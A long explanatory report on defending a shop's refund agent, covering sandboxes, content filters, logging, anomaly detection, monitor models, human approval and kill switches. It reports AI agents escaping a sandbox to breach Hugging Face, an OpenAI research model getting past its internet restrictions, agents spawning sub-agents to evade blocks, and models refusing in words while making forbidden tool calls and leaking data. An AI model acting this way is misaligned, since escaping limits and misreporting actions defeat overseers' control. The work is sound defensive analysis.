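OpenShell is free and runs on ordinary processors, while Sentry requires supported NVIDIA hardware. The Free Press Journal points out that NVIDIA launched Sentry as a reference design, which partners still had to turn into products. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that by 21 October the wider architecture was available and could run on operating systems from AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Some customers of those clouds may still be unable to use Sentry, so the shop would have to ask whether its provider offers BlueField-4.

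### NVIDIA's claims

NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. HotHardware noted at the launch that there were few details behind this figure. Even if it is accurate, the time Sentry takes to recognise a problem matters more to the shop. The refund agent makes a call about every 0.7 seconds, so stopping it within milliseconds would usually prevent the next call. But if the problem went unnoticed for ten minutes, the agent would have made more than 800 calls.

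Pogorelec also reports NVIDIA's claim that running Sentry on BlueField-4 can increase the number of agents a system supports by up to 20%, but gives no details of the comparison. According to Reuters' *Nvidia releases safety software tools to stop AI agents from misbehaving*, Ali Golshan of NVIDIA said the tools use mathematical methods to detect an agent that creates sub-agents to get around a block. Such detection would be valuable after an incident that involved 700 agents, but Reuters reports no detection rate or number of false alarms.

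The boldest claim is about the Hugging Face breach. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice president, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if frontier labs had used it early on to evaluate models. Reuters used the stronger "would have" in its opening sentence.

His claim is plausible. A supervisor that refused all unlisted destinations could have blocked the route to Hugging Face, and Sentry could have kept working after the agents escaped their software sandbox. But OpenAI also thought it had isolated its agents, and the agents found flaws in its software. OpenShell may have flaws too. Sentry is a second barrier, but it enforces rules that the operator writes, and the operator could permit the wrong connection, for example by misconfiguring a test.

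A cybersecurity evaluation is also hard to monitor for suspicious behaviour, since the agents are supposed to attack computers. A monitor would have to detect when an attack moved from a practice target to a real company. A strict list of permitted addresses could do this more reliably than a classifier.

A convincing test would repeat the evaluation in a similar environment, with and without the platform, using agents that had time to look for the platform's weaknesses. Reuters, HotHardware and Hardwareluxx mention no independent test, and Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent unwanted behaviour. NVIDIA also has commercial reasons to make the claim. It was buying Hugging Face at the time, and *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that restrictions on AI development would probably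 reduce NVIDIA's chip sales.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is integrating OpenShell and BlueField with its service for running Claude agents. This suggests a leading developer finds the design useful, but Boitano would not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to use it to monitor their training runs.

Sentry would probably add little for the refund agent. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* points out that the platform doesn't prevent an agent from making mistakes. This agent can't run code and has only two connections, and a fraudster seeking an undeserved refund needs only those. A coding agent with a command line and thirty permitted websites has far more ways to get out, so a second barrier on separate hardware would be more useful there.

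## Detecting attacks and unusual behaviour

A fraudster who talks the refund agent into an undeserved $150 payment uses only permitted connections and stays within the written rules. To catch the fraud, the shop has to judge the text the agent reads or look for unusual patterns in what the agent does. Both methods rely on estimates, so they miss some attacks and flag some honest customers.

### How a filter turns a score into a block

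Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Google's Model Armor are content filters. Each uses a classifier to score text and blocks the text if the score crosses a threshold.

The result depends on which text the company sends to be checked. Microsoft distinguishes attacks in a user's own prompt from attacks hidden in documents, emails and web pages, and it can scan what a tool returns as well as what the user types. The email about the broken grinder could contain either kind of attack, because the customer is both the user and a stranger whose text may contain hidden instructions. The shop should have the email checked for both, and should also check any delivery notes a tool returns.

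AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that Bedrock sorts text into four levels of confidence, from none to high, for each of six categories, including prompt attacks. The customer chooses a filter strength, and a stronger filter also blocks text that the classifier is less sure about. "High" is therefore the strictest setting in Bedrock, but "HIGH" is the least strict in Model Armor, where Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* defines it as flagging only what the classifier is highly confident about. An administrator who copied the setting from one cloud to the other would get the opposite of what she wanted. Prompt Shields returns only true or false for the prompt and for each document.

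In June 2026 AWS added a way to run single checks at any step of an agent's loop (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). Each check returns a score between 0 and 1. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, the service doesn't block anything itself, so the customer's code has to act on the score. If that code crashes or ignores the score, the attack goes through.

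Suppose an honest customer writes, "Ignore my last message and refund the grinder instead." This resembles an injection, and a classifier might give it a score of 0.6. A politely worded real injection might score 0.7. A threshold of 0.5 blocks both emails, and 0.9 allows both. A threshold of 0.65 would separate them, but the shop can only know that after seeing the two scores, and in the next pair the honest email may score higher than the injection.

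### What the tests found

Two comparisons give enough detail to show both kinds of error. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* covers three large, unnamed cloud platforms at their strictest settings in early 2025. Li, Li and colleagues' *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) compares four named products on samples from eight public datasets. The Unit 42 figures are for filters on incoming prompts.

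| Test | Filter | Attacks caught | Harmless samples wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Platform 1 | 65 of 123 (53%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| Unit 42 | Platform 2 | 112 of 123 (91%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| Unit 42 | Platform 3 | 114 of 123 (93%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |
| Li and colleagues | AWS | 743 of 852 (87.2%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Li and colleagues | Microsoft Azure | 715 of 852 (83.9%) | 24 of 166 (14.5%) |
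| Li and colleagues | Lakera Guard | 812 of 852 (95.3%) | 21 of 166 (12.7%) |
| Li and colleagues | DKnownAI Guard | 822 of 852 (96.5%) | 16 of 166 (9.6%) |

Platform 3 caught only two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts, 95 of them mathematics questions. Filters on the model's answers caught almost nothing in Unit 42's test, partly because the model often refused by itself, leaving nothing to block. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products. The test's attacks all tried to get forbidden content out of a chatbot, which is a different task from persuading an agent to issue a refund.

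Li and colleagues work for the company that makes DKnownAI Guard, the winner of their comparison. It beat AWS on the harmless samples by only one sample. The researchers took these samples from collections of attacks, keeping those that human reviewers judged to pose no real threat. Ordinary customers would therefore probably trigger fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

The consultancy Wavestone tested the three cloud filters at their default settings. Its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* reports that each blocked 95% to 97% of the attack prompts from an automated tool, and that Azure's filter never blocked a legitimate prompt. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also reports a false alarm rate of zero for Azure on finance text, compared with 11% to 15% for Bedrock. Li and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 14.5% for Azure, but they counted any severity above zero as a block. Published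 error rates therefore depend heavily on the samples and settings, so the shop would have to measure its filter on its own tickets.

Classifiers also perform worse on unfamiliar text. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), with the false alarm rate set at 5%, a small language model trained as a detector caught 94% of injections in data like its training data but 52% in data from other sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared two ready-made detectors built on the same base model. One caught only 8% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in material the agent reads) and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. The other caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. *PIArena* (2026) likewise found that defences which had done well in their original tests generalised poorly.

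Vissers's *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails* summarises a joint study by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, which found that attackers who adapt to a filter do far better than fixed test sets suggest.

A filter is still worth having because it is cheap. If each of the shop's 120,000 calls added 2,000 characters of new text, checking it all would cost $36 a day with Bedrock and $91 with Azure at the prices Wavestone lists. The shop saves money if the filter stops one undeserved refund a day, as long as it doesn't drive away honest customers.

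### When the text is safe and the tool call is not

Filters mostly judge language, while agents do damage through tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether a model that refuses in words also refrains from acting. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data the models were not supposed to access. One version of the system prompt was neutral, one urged caution and one urged tool use. The experiment produced 17,420 usable runs, including 3,887 with legitimate requests for comparison.

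A run counted as a gap if the model attempted a forbidden tool call but its final message refused the request and contained no personal data. Even with the cautious prompt, 219 of the attack runs (about 5%) were gaps. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of its 266 refusals (79%), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7% of its refusals.

Claude's overall record looks much better than the other models', but much of the difference came from using fewer tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of attack runs. For every model, between 76% and 89% of the runs with at least one tool call included a forbidden call.

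Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but their scoring doesn't establish this, because they scored only the final message, after all tool calls had finished. A model that opened a patient's record and then declined to pass the data on would count as a gap, though that is a milder failure than refusing while still making the forbidden call. In four of the six fields, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, whatever its arguments. The order hardly matters for a refund, because the money has already gone by the time the agent refuses.

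A filter on the agent's replies would pass "I'm sorry, we can't refund this order" even if the agent had just refunded it, so the shop also has to check the name and arguments of each tool call. GPT-5.2 sometimes wrote "[REDACTED]" in its answer while the arguments of its tool call contained the real social security number. A search for personal data in the replies would have missed it. Arnav Garg of the security company Rubrik, quoted in IT Brew's *Agentic AI*, says the failures in real incidents were in tools, configuration and network paths that conversational filters don't cover.

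In other runs, software blocked the forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. With the neutral prompt, this reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, although the test was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points. Refused calls are worth recording because a gateway can block them without stopping the attempts.

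### What to record about each call

Help Net Security reports that SANS and AWS recommend sending every prompt, tool call and response to storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct how the agent reached a decision. For the grinder refund, a useful record might look like this.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | 14:03:07, ticket 48213, call 9 | What came before and after? |
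| Agent | Refund agent, with the versions of its model and prompt | Did an update change its behaviour? |
| Person represented | The signed-in customer | Whose authority did the agent use? |
| Input to the model | The email and the order record | Did an injected instruction cause the call? |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, order 7731, $150 | What exactly did the agent request? |
| Checks | Allowed under version 6 of the $200 rule, filter score 0.12 | Which control let it through? |
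| Result | Payment number, $150 paid | What actually happened? |

The session number matters because steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into harm, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Opening an order, changing its delivery address and refunding it are each normal, but doing all three on one order may give a fraudster both the grinder and the money. A trace, which links the records of one task in sequence, shows these steps together. The shop should also be able to search by order number, because the fraudster may have spread the steps over three tickets.

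Something other than the agent has to write the log. An attacker who has hijacked the agent would want to delete the evidence, and even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may describe its actions wrongly, since its description is more model output. The gateway can write each record before it forwards the call, and send the record to storage where the agent has no permissions. The shop can then compare the gateway's log with the payment service's records. The most serious finding would be a payment that appears only in the payment service's records, because it reached the service without going through the gateway.

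For an agent that runs code, the operating system's log adds a third source. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports that the security company Sysdig found, in early data from its own product, that the operating system's kernel records about seven processes for every action an agent logs. A coding agent may log "ran the tests", while the kernel records each program the tests started and each file they opened. Loris Degioanni, Sysdig's chief technology officer, regards the agent's account as context and treats any disagreement between it and the system's record as a detection in itself.

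An agent that has taken over the kernel could tamper with the kernel's record, although Sysdig, which sells this kind of monitoring, claims that a rogue agent can't. Copying the records off the machine as soon as they are written limits the damage, and monitoring from separate hardware, as NVIDIA's Sentry does, avoids relying on that kernel. The kernel's record also doesn't show what an action is for. For the refund agent, it would show encrypted traffic to the gateway but nothing about $150 or a grinder. However, this agent isn't allowed to start any programs, so a single new process in the record would justify an alarm.

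### Thirty days of normal behaviour

Some attacks can be detected only by comparing the agent's actions with a behavioural baseline, which describes what the agent usually does. The baseline might include how many calls the agent makes per ticket, the order in which it uses tools and how often a ticket ends in a refund. Baselines for human staff don't work for agents. For example, the refund agent opens 10,000 orders a day, which would alarm a security team if an employee did it.

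SANS and AWS advise companies to start with their riskiest agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning detection rules. Help Net Security points out that these agents are running during those 30 days. In that time the refund agent would handle 300,000 tickets and make 3.6 million calls. If 12 calls a day each paid out an undeserved $150, the shop would lose $54,000 before it had a tuned detector. The fraud would also become part of the baseline, so the detector might treat it as normal.

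The shop could reduce this exposure by giving the agent only 500 tickets a day for the first month. That would still provide data on 15,000 tickets, and if fraud fell in proportion, the loss would be $2,700. Staff could check a random sample of these tickets to avoid teaching the detector that fraud is normal. The written rules at the gateway work from the first day because they need no baseline. A baseline from one month in spring is a poor guide to the weeks after Christmas, and a new version of the model may behave differently enough to require a new baseline.

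Even with a good baseline, the shop can miss a thief who steals slowly. Suppose it handles 10,000 tickets a day and 30% normally end in a refund, or 3,000. If tickets are independent, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average would go off at about 3,137 refunds. A fraudster who added 100 refunds a day, worth $15,000 in total, would stay below it on most days. Real sales vary more than this calculation assumes, so the shop would need a wider margin. It would catch the fraudster sooner with narrower measures, such as refunds per payment card or refunds to accounts opened that week.

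Detection speed also matters. SANS and AWS suggest measuring how many minutes a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. Software that read the refund agent's log once a night could detect a problem up to 120,000 calls after it began.

### Predicting a violation before it happens

A baseline can reveal unusual behaviour only after it has happened. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to warn earlier by using past runs to estimate how likely the agent is to break a safety rule later.

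Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and each combination of answers becomes a state. ProbGuard then counts in recorded runs how often the agent moved from one state to another. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move that is possible in principle, so that it doesn't treat a move as impossible merely because nobody has recorded it. While the agent works, ProbGuard calculates the probability that it will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if

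*P*(safe) < θ

where θ is a threshold the operator chooses. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

In the shop, one state might be "the agent has paid a partial refund and the ticket is still open". Suppose the agent requested a second refund in 20% of such cases in past runs, and 70% of those requests took the order over its limit. The probability of a violation is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so *P*(safe) is 0.86. If θ is 0.9, *P*(safe) is below the threshold, and ProbGuard would add a warning to the model's context before the agent requested a second refund.

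A written rule on total refunds would stop the second payment with certainty, so this case doesn't need ProbGuard. It is more useful when refusing the last step would be too late. Wang and colleagues give the example of a household robot that leaves the kitchen with the stove on. Nothing is wrong at first, but the danger grows the longer the stove stays on.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated driving and household tasks. In seven driving scenarios, it gave a warning before every violation. They report no false alarms at θ = 0.3, where average warning times ranged from 0.01 seconds, which is too short to be useful, to 15.84 seconds. At θ = 0.7, the longest average was 38.66 seconds. The driving system was not a language model, but the method doesn't depend on whether the system is one.

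The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini. Warnings from the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. The strictest version, which halted the agent, reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agent and about 100 milliseconds for the driving system.

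ProbGuard's estimate has a mathematical bound on its error, given enough recorded runs. The driving tests used 30 runs per scenario, far fewer than the bound requires. The shop could collect runs more easily, with 10,000 tickets a day, but it would have trouble choosing the states. Its records contain no yes-or-no fact that shows whether the grinder is really broken, so a lying customer's ticket passes through the same states as an honest customer's.

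### Twelve harmful calls among 120,000

Suppose that 12 of the refund agent's 120,000 daily calls are harmful, and that a detector catches 95% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It catches 0.95 × 12, or about 11 harmful calls. It also flags 0.01 × 119,988, or about 1,200 harmless ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

11.4 / (11.4 + 1,199.9) ≈ 0.94%

or about one in 106. This is the base-rate problem: when harmful calls are rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the alarms. If an employee needed five minutes per alarm, the shop would need about 101 hours of work a day, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. After a hundred false alarms in a row, those people would probably start closing them unread.

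Blocking every flagged call would avoid the staff costs but upset customers. If the false alarms were independent, about 11% of harmless tickets (1 − 0.99¹²) would contain at least one.

For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 10,500. Published tests are far too small to establish such a rate. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), several classifiers raised no false alarms on 125 harmless prompts. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.9%, which would mean almost 3,500 false alarms a day at the shop. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 37,000 harmless samples with no false alarms.

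A second detector with the same error rates helps a lot if it makes different mistakes.

| Arrangement | Harmful calls flagged per day | Harmless calls flagged per day |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 11.4 | 1,200 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 10.8 | 12 |
| Both must agree, and the second repeats 20% of the first one's false alarms | 10.8 | 240 |
| Either can raise the alarm, independent errors | 12.0 | 2,388 |

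Requiring both classifiers to agree roughly doubles the number of missed harmful calls, from 0.6 to 1.2 a day. If their errors are independent, only about 23 alarms are left to review, which takes under two hours. The third row is more realistic for two classifiers that read the same email, because the customer who wrote "Ignore my last message" may confuse both. A second check works better if it uses other information, such as whether the customer has claimed four broken grinders this year.

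The shop can also run the detector only on calls that could pay out money. If each ticket had one such call, and all 12 harmful calls were among these 10,000, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms instead of 1,200. It would miss harmful calls that only read data, so the shop would have to rely on narrow permissions to prevent those.

### One model watching another

A general language model can serve as the second check, because it can read the whole conversation and consider whether a refund makes sense. *WARD* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a guard for two agents that used websites. Average attack success fell from 33.7% to 13.6% for one agent and from 77.0% to 23.9% for the other. Defensive instructions in the system prompt barely helped, leaving attack success at 33.0% and 75.0%. GPT-4o is now an old model, but a guard that lets 14% or 24% of attacks succeed would still be inadequate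 for a shop.

The guard's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested a Llama model as a judge with four wordings of its instructions. With one wording, it caught 11% of indirect injections and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless prompts. With another, it caught 93% and wrongly flagged 18.9%. Changing the wording therefore had much the same effect as moving a filter's threshold, but the effect was less predictable.

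A watching model costs more than a filter. If it read 3,000 tokens (word fragments) for each of the 120,000 calls, it would process 360 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $3 per million, that would cost $1,080 a day, compared with $36 for Model Armor at the price Wavestone gives. It is also slower. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), whose authors built one of the models they compared, measured median delays between 14 and 72 milliseconds for five specialised guard models. Over a ticket's 12 calls, that adds less than a second. A large model that needed two seconds per check would add 24 seconds. The shop could run the check alongside the call to avoid the delay, but an alarm about a refund might then arrive after the payment.

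The watching model may also share the agent's weaknesses. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages with injected instructions, once as agents with a task and once as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model had followed an injection as an agent, the same model recognised it as an attack when acting as a detector. It failed to recognise the other 26%. Looking for an attack is a different job from finishing a task, so a second copy of the agent's model can catch many of the agent's failures. A model from another developer may have different weaknesses, though developers train their models on much the same public text. Either kind of watching model has to read the attacker's text to judge it, so an attacker can write instructions for the watching model too.

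Among the leading models in *BrowseSafe++*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false alarm rate, between 3.8% and 4.8%. If it checked all of the shop's calls, it would raise roughly 4,500 to 5,800 false alarms a day, far more than the 1% detector. It would be more useful as a second check on the roughly 1,200 calls that the cheaper detector flags. It would process fewer than 4 million tokens a day and delay only about 1% of calls. If its errors were independent of the detector's, about 45 to 58 false alarms would remain for staff. The real number would probably be higher, since an email strange enough to trigger a false alarm in the first check is more likely to trigger one in the second.

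## Approving, stopping and undoing actions

When a detector flags a suspicious refund, a person or a program still has to respond. The shop can hold the refund until an employee approves it, stop the agent before it pays another, or try to recover the money.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the agent proposes a $260 refund for a broken espresso machine. The amount is above the agent's limit, so the gateway holds the call for an employee to approve or reject. If she sees only the agent's summary ("machine arrived broken, refund recommended"), she is relying on text that an attacker could control by hijacking the agent. She needs to see the call itself, with the order number, amount and payment method, next to the price, delivery date and earlier refunds from the shop's own records. The screen should also show which rule held the call and whether the shop could reverse the payment.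 It can include the customer's email if it clearly labels the text as the customer's.

Her approval should apply only to the call she saw. If the gateway recorded only that she had approved the ticket, the agent could raise the amount to $900 before sending the request. The gateway should store the call she saw and send it once, unchanged. She should approve it through her own login, on a page the agent can't operate, and the gateway should refuse any request that nobody answers in time.

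The shop should ask for approval only where a person can add something. If a refund exceeds the price the customer paid, the gateway can refuse it without asking anyone. A photograph of a broken machine needs human judgement. Even then, a review is worth its cost only if

*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the call is harmful, *L* is the loss if it goes through, *q* is the probability that the reviewer notices, and *c* is the cost of the review. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, a 30-second review costs about $0.21. If one refund in 1,000 is undeserved, a perfect reviewer saves an average of $0.15 on each $150 refund, which is less than the review costs. On $900 refunds, a reviewer who notices half of the undeserved ones saves $0.45 per review. If she notices only 5% of them, she saves less than $0.05, and the shop would do better not to ask her.

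### Approval fatigue

If 2% of the agent's 120,000 daily calls need approval, employees have to review 2,400 calls a day. At 30 seconds each, that takes 20 hours. If requests arrived evenly over day and night, they would keep one person busy for 50 minutes of every hour. But real requests bunch together. In an evening hour with twice the average number, 200 would arrive and one person could review 120, so 80 customers would still be waiting at the end of the hour.

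People also stop reading approval prompts, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off.

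Anthropic also tested how well people judge the prompts they do read. The website Hyrax reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on.

The decline suggests fatigue, but even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Many of them probably couldn't tell from the prompt that a command was dangerous, which more rest would not fix. The shop's employees might do better, because refunds are easier to understand than commands and checking them is their job. But if three people shared the day's 2,400 requests, each would reach their fiftieth within about half an hour. At a detection rate of 5%, they would stop fewer than one of the day's 12 harmful calls on average.

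One remedy is a sandbox, where an agent can work without asking for approval because the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to configure every new capability. The maintenance is a serious drawback for a coding agent but a small one for the refund agent, whose tools rarely change.

Another remedy is to let a classifier read each request first, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic made this mode the default for individual and Team plans in August 2026, but Hyrax notes that customers who use Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud still have to turn it on. Anthropic's detection rate comes from testing its own product, though Tether's developers found a similar rate on other attacks. If a classifier flagged 10% of the shop's 2,400 requests and employees reviewed only those, review time would fall from 20 hours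 to two. At a detection rate of 89%, about one of the 12 harmful calls would get through unreviewed, so the shop should still have a person review the largest refunds.

The shop could also ask for approval less often by grouping several actions into one request. According to Hyrax, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully and click through the prompts. The difference may also be partly because most single commands are harmless, while people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Still, a plan gives the approver more context. For the espresso machine, the plan could be to open the order, refund $260 to the original card and send a standard reply. The employee would make one decision about the whole ticket, and the gateway would then have to refuse any call outside the plan.

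### What each kind of stop leaves running

In September 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether it was supposed to. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, enough time for the refund agent to make 12,500 calls.

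The shop therefore has to decide in advance who may stop the agent and how. Each method leaves something running.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New logins and new tokens | Tokens already issued, and the agent's own programs |
| Cut egress | Traffic from the agent's machine | Programs on that machine, and payments already waiting at the payment service |
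| Disable the refund tool at the gateway | Refunds through the gateway | The agent's other tools, and any route around the gateway |
| Quarantine the machine (cut it off but keep its memory and files for investigators) | Contact between that machine and other systems | Other machines with the same agent, and stolen credentials in use elsewhere |
| Block access to the model | The agent's next decision | Programs and scheduled jobs the agent has already started |

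If the agent issues a run of mistaken refunds, the shop should first disable the refund tool. This takes effect at the next call, and the agent can keep answering questions about deliveries. If someone has hijacked the agent, the shop should also quarantine its machines, hold pending payments, and revoke the agent's credentials, including any standing approval that lets a service renew its tokens. It must also turn off automatic restarts, because cloud platforms often restart a program that has stopped.

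The scope of a stop should match the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes stops that block credentials for one request, one session, one agent or a whole account. Closing the session is enough to deal with one suspicious email. About 35 sessions of the refund agent run at once, though, so closing one does little about a fault they all share.

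On 9 November 2026, OpenAI announced a new way to stop its research jobs. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job gets an identification number from a central service called Control Room. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the check returns "no". OpenAI put the check in this software because researchers constantly change the code of individual jobs, while all requests to models pass through a few central routes.

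CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that a stopped job's own process may keep running, though it gets no more output from the model. OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system. A job that reached a model by another route would escape the check, and The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that OpenAI constantly looks for such cases.

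### The cost of a slow stop

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent's sessions issue two wrongful refunds a second at $150 each. In one minute the shop loses 2 × 60 × $150 = $18,000. If an employee then revokes the agent's credentials, but tokens already issued stay valid for another 15 minutes, the shop can lose a further 2 × 900 × $150 = $270,000.

A shop's payment service may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, because the service can check the token's signature and expiry date without contacting the service that issued it. The shop could issue tokens that last only a minute, or have the payment service check a list of revoked tokens before every refund. Disabling the refund tool at the gateway is quicker, as long as the tokens work only through the gateway.

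Control Room has a similar delay. OpenAI says that a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after a stop order, because the system stores recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests. In 35 seconds, the faulty refund agent would pay out $10,500. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The time before anyone gives the order can matter more. The total loss is

loss = refunds per second × average refund × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

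with all three times in seconds. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that its staff had 30 minutes to verify an alert. At the shop, half an hour of verification would cost $540,000. Pausing the agent for the same half hour would delay about 208 tickets, so the shop should pause refunds first and investigate afterwards.

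Most alarms are false, so a weak alarm should pause only one ticket. A much stronger one, such as 20 refunds in a minute when seven would be high, should pause all refunds without waiting for a person. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* calls such automatic triggers circuit breakers. Even a simple limit of ten refunds a minute would reduce the loss over 15 minutes from $270,000 to $22,500.

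OpenAI told Congress that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases. An automatic stop still depends on detection, which is weak for subtle misbehaviour. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Counting refunds per minute is far more reliable, but only for detecting sudden losses.

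### Failing closed and failing open

The controls can also break. If the gateway can't reach the policy engine, it can fail closed and block every refund, or fail open and allow every refund.

If the engine is down for an hour, the agent handles about 417 tickets without it. If 30% of those normally end in a refund, failing closed delays 125 refunds worth $18,750. Failing open would pay those customers on time, but nothing at the gateway would enforce the $200 limit. An attacker who knew this could overload the engine and then ask for a $2,000 refund. If the gateway fails closed, the same attack only delays refunds, and employees can pay urgent ones under their own logins.

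The refund tool should therefore fail closed. The gateway should also refuse refunds if it can't write to the log, because the shop couldn't investigate unlogged refunds later. The returns policy tool can fail open, since reading the policy does no harm. If the content filter breaks, the tickets can go to staff.

Control Room fails closed too. If the service goes down, it blocks all requests to the models it covers until it recovers. The Insider reports that OpenAI applied this first to research on its most advanced models and planned to extend it to the rest within days. A company can accept a halt in research more easily than a halt in data-centre cooling, for example. If an agent controls the cooling, refusing all its actions could let the machines overheat, so that system needs a safe default, such as running the fans at full speed.

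If the connection fails just after the gateway sends a refund, the gateway can't determine whether the refund went through, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The shop can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number and having the payment service ignore requests that repeat a number.

### Undoing what the agent did

Actions are easiest to undo before they take effect. With staged changes, an agent writes its changes to a draft or a copy, and a person or a program checks them before they reach the real system. For example, a coding agent can work on a separate copy of the code, and the refund agent could record a new delivery address as pending until the warehouse packs the parcel.

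Delayed payment does the same for money. If the payment service held every refund for 24 hours, the shop could cancel all 1,800 refunds from the 15-minute fault as long as it noticed within a day. Honest customers would wait a day longer, though card refunds often take several days anyway. The hold must be in the payment service, where the agent can't shorten it. If nobody checks the waiting refunds, a fraudster who takes a few a day will still be paid, just a day later.

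Once the shop has paid a refund, it can't simply cancel it and needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the first one. Here that means charging the customer again, which may require consent and fails if the customer has closed the card. At five minutes per case, pursuing 1,800 customers would take 150 hours. Compensation can also fail because circumstances have changed. For example, the shop can't reinstate an order the agent cancelled if it has since sold the last grinder. When an agent has taken several steps, the shop usually has to undo them in reverse order, using the gateway's log instead of the agent's own description of what it did.

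Backups restore deleted or damaged data. They should be in a separate account that none of the agent's credentials can reach, with a minimum storage period that nobody can shorten quickly. PocketOS had backups, but one token could delete them along with the live data. The shop should also practise restoring a backup, because an untested one may be incomplete.

TechTarget describes returning a database to a known safe state. This is harder when the agent has also acted outside the database. If the shop restores last night's copy, it loses every legitimate order placed since then. It also loses its record of today's refunds, which the bank has already paid, so the agent could pay them all again. The shop would have to add the refunds back from the payment service's records before restarting the agent.

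Some actions can't be undone. If the agent tells a stalker where a customer lives, the shop can't take that information back. Replacing a leaked password doesn't recover what a thief has already copied, and correcting an email with wrong safety advice about a grinder doesn't heal someone who was injured by following the advice. For such actions, the shop has to rely on narrow permissions and approval.

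### The dispute over kill switches

People use "kill switch" both for a company's way of stopping its own agent and for a government's power to shut down a model that serves millions of people. Few of the objections to the government's power apply to a shop that wants to stop its own refund agent.

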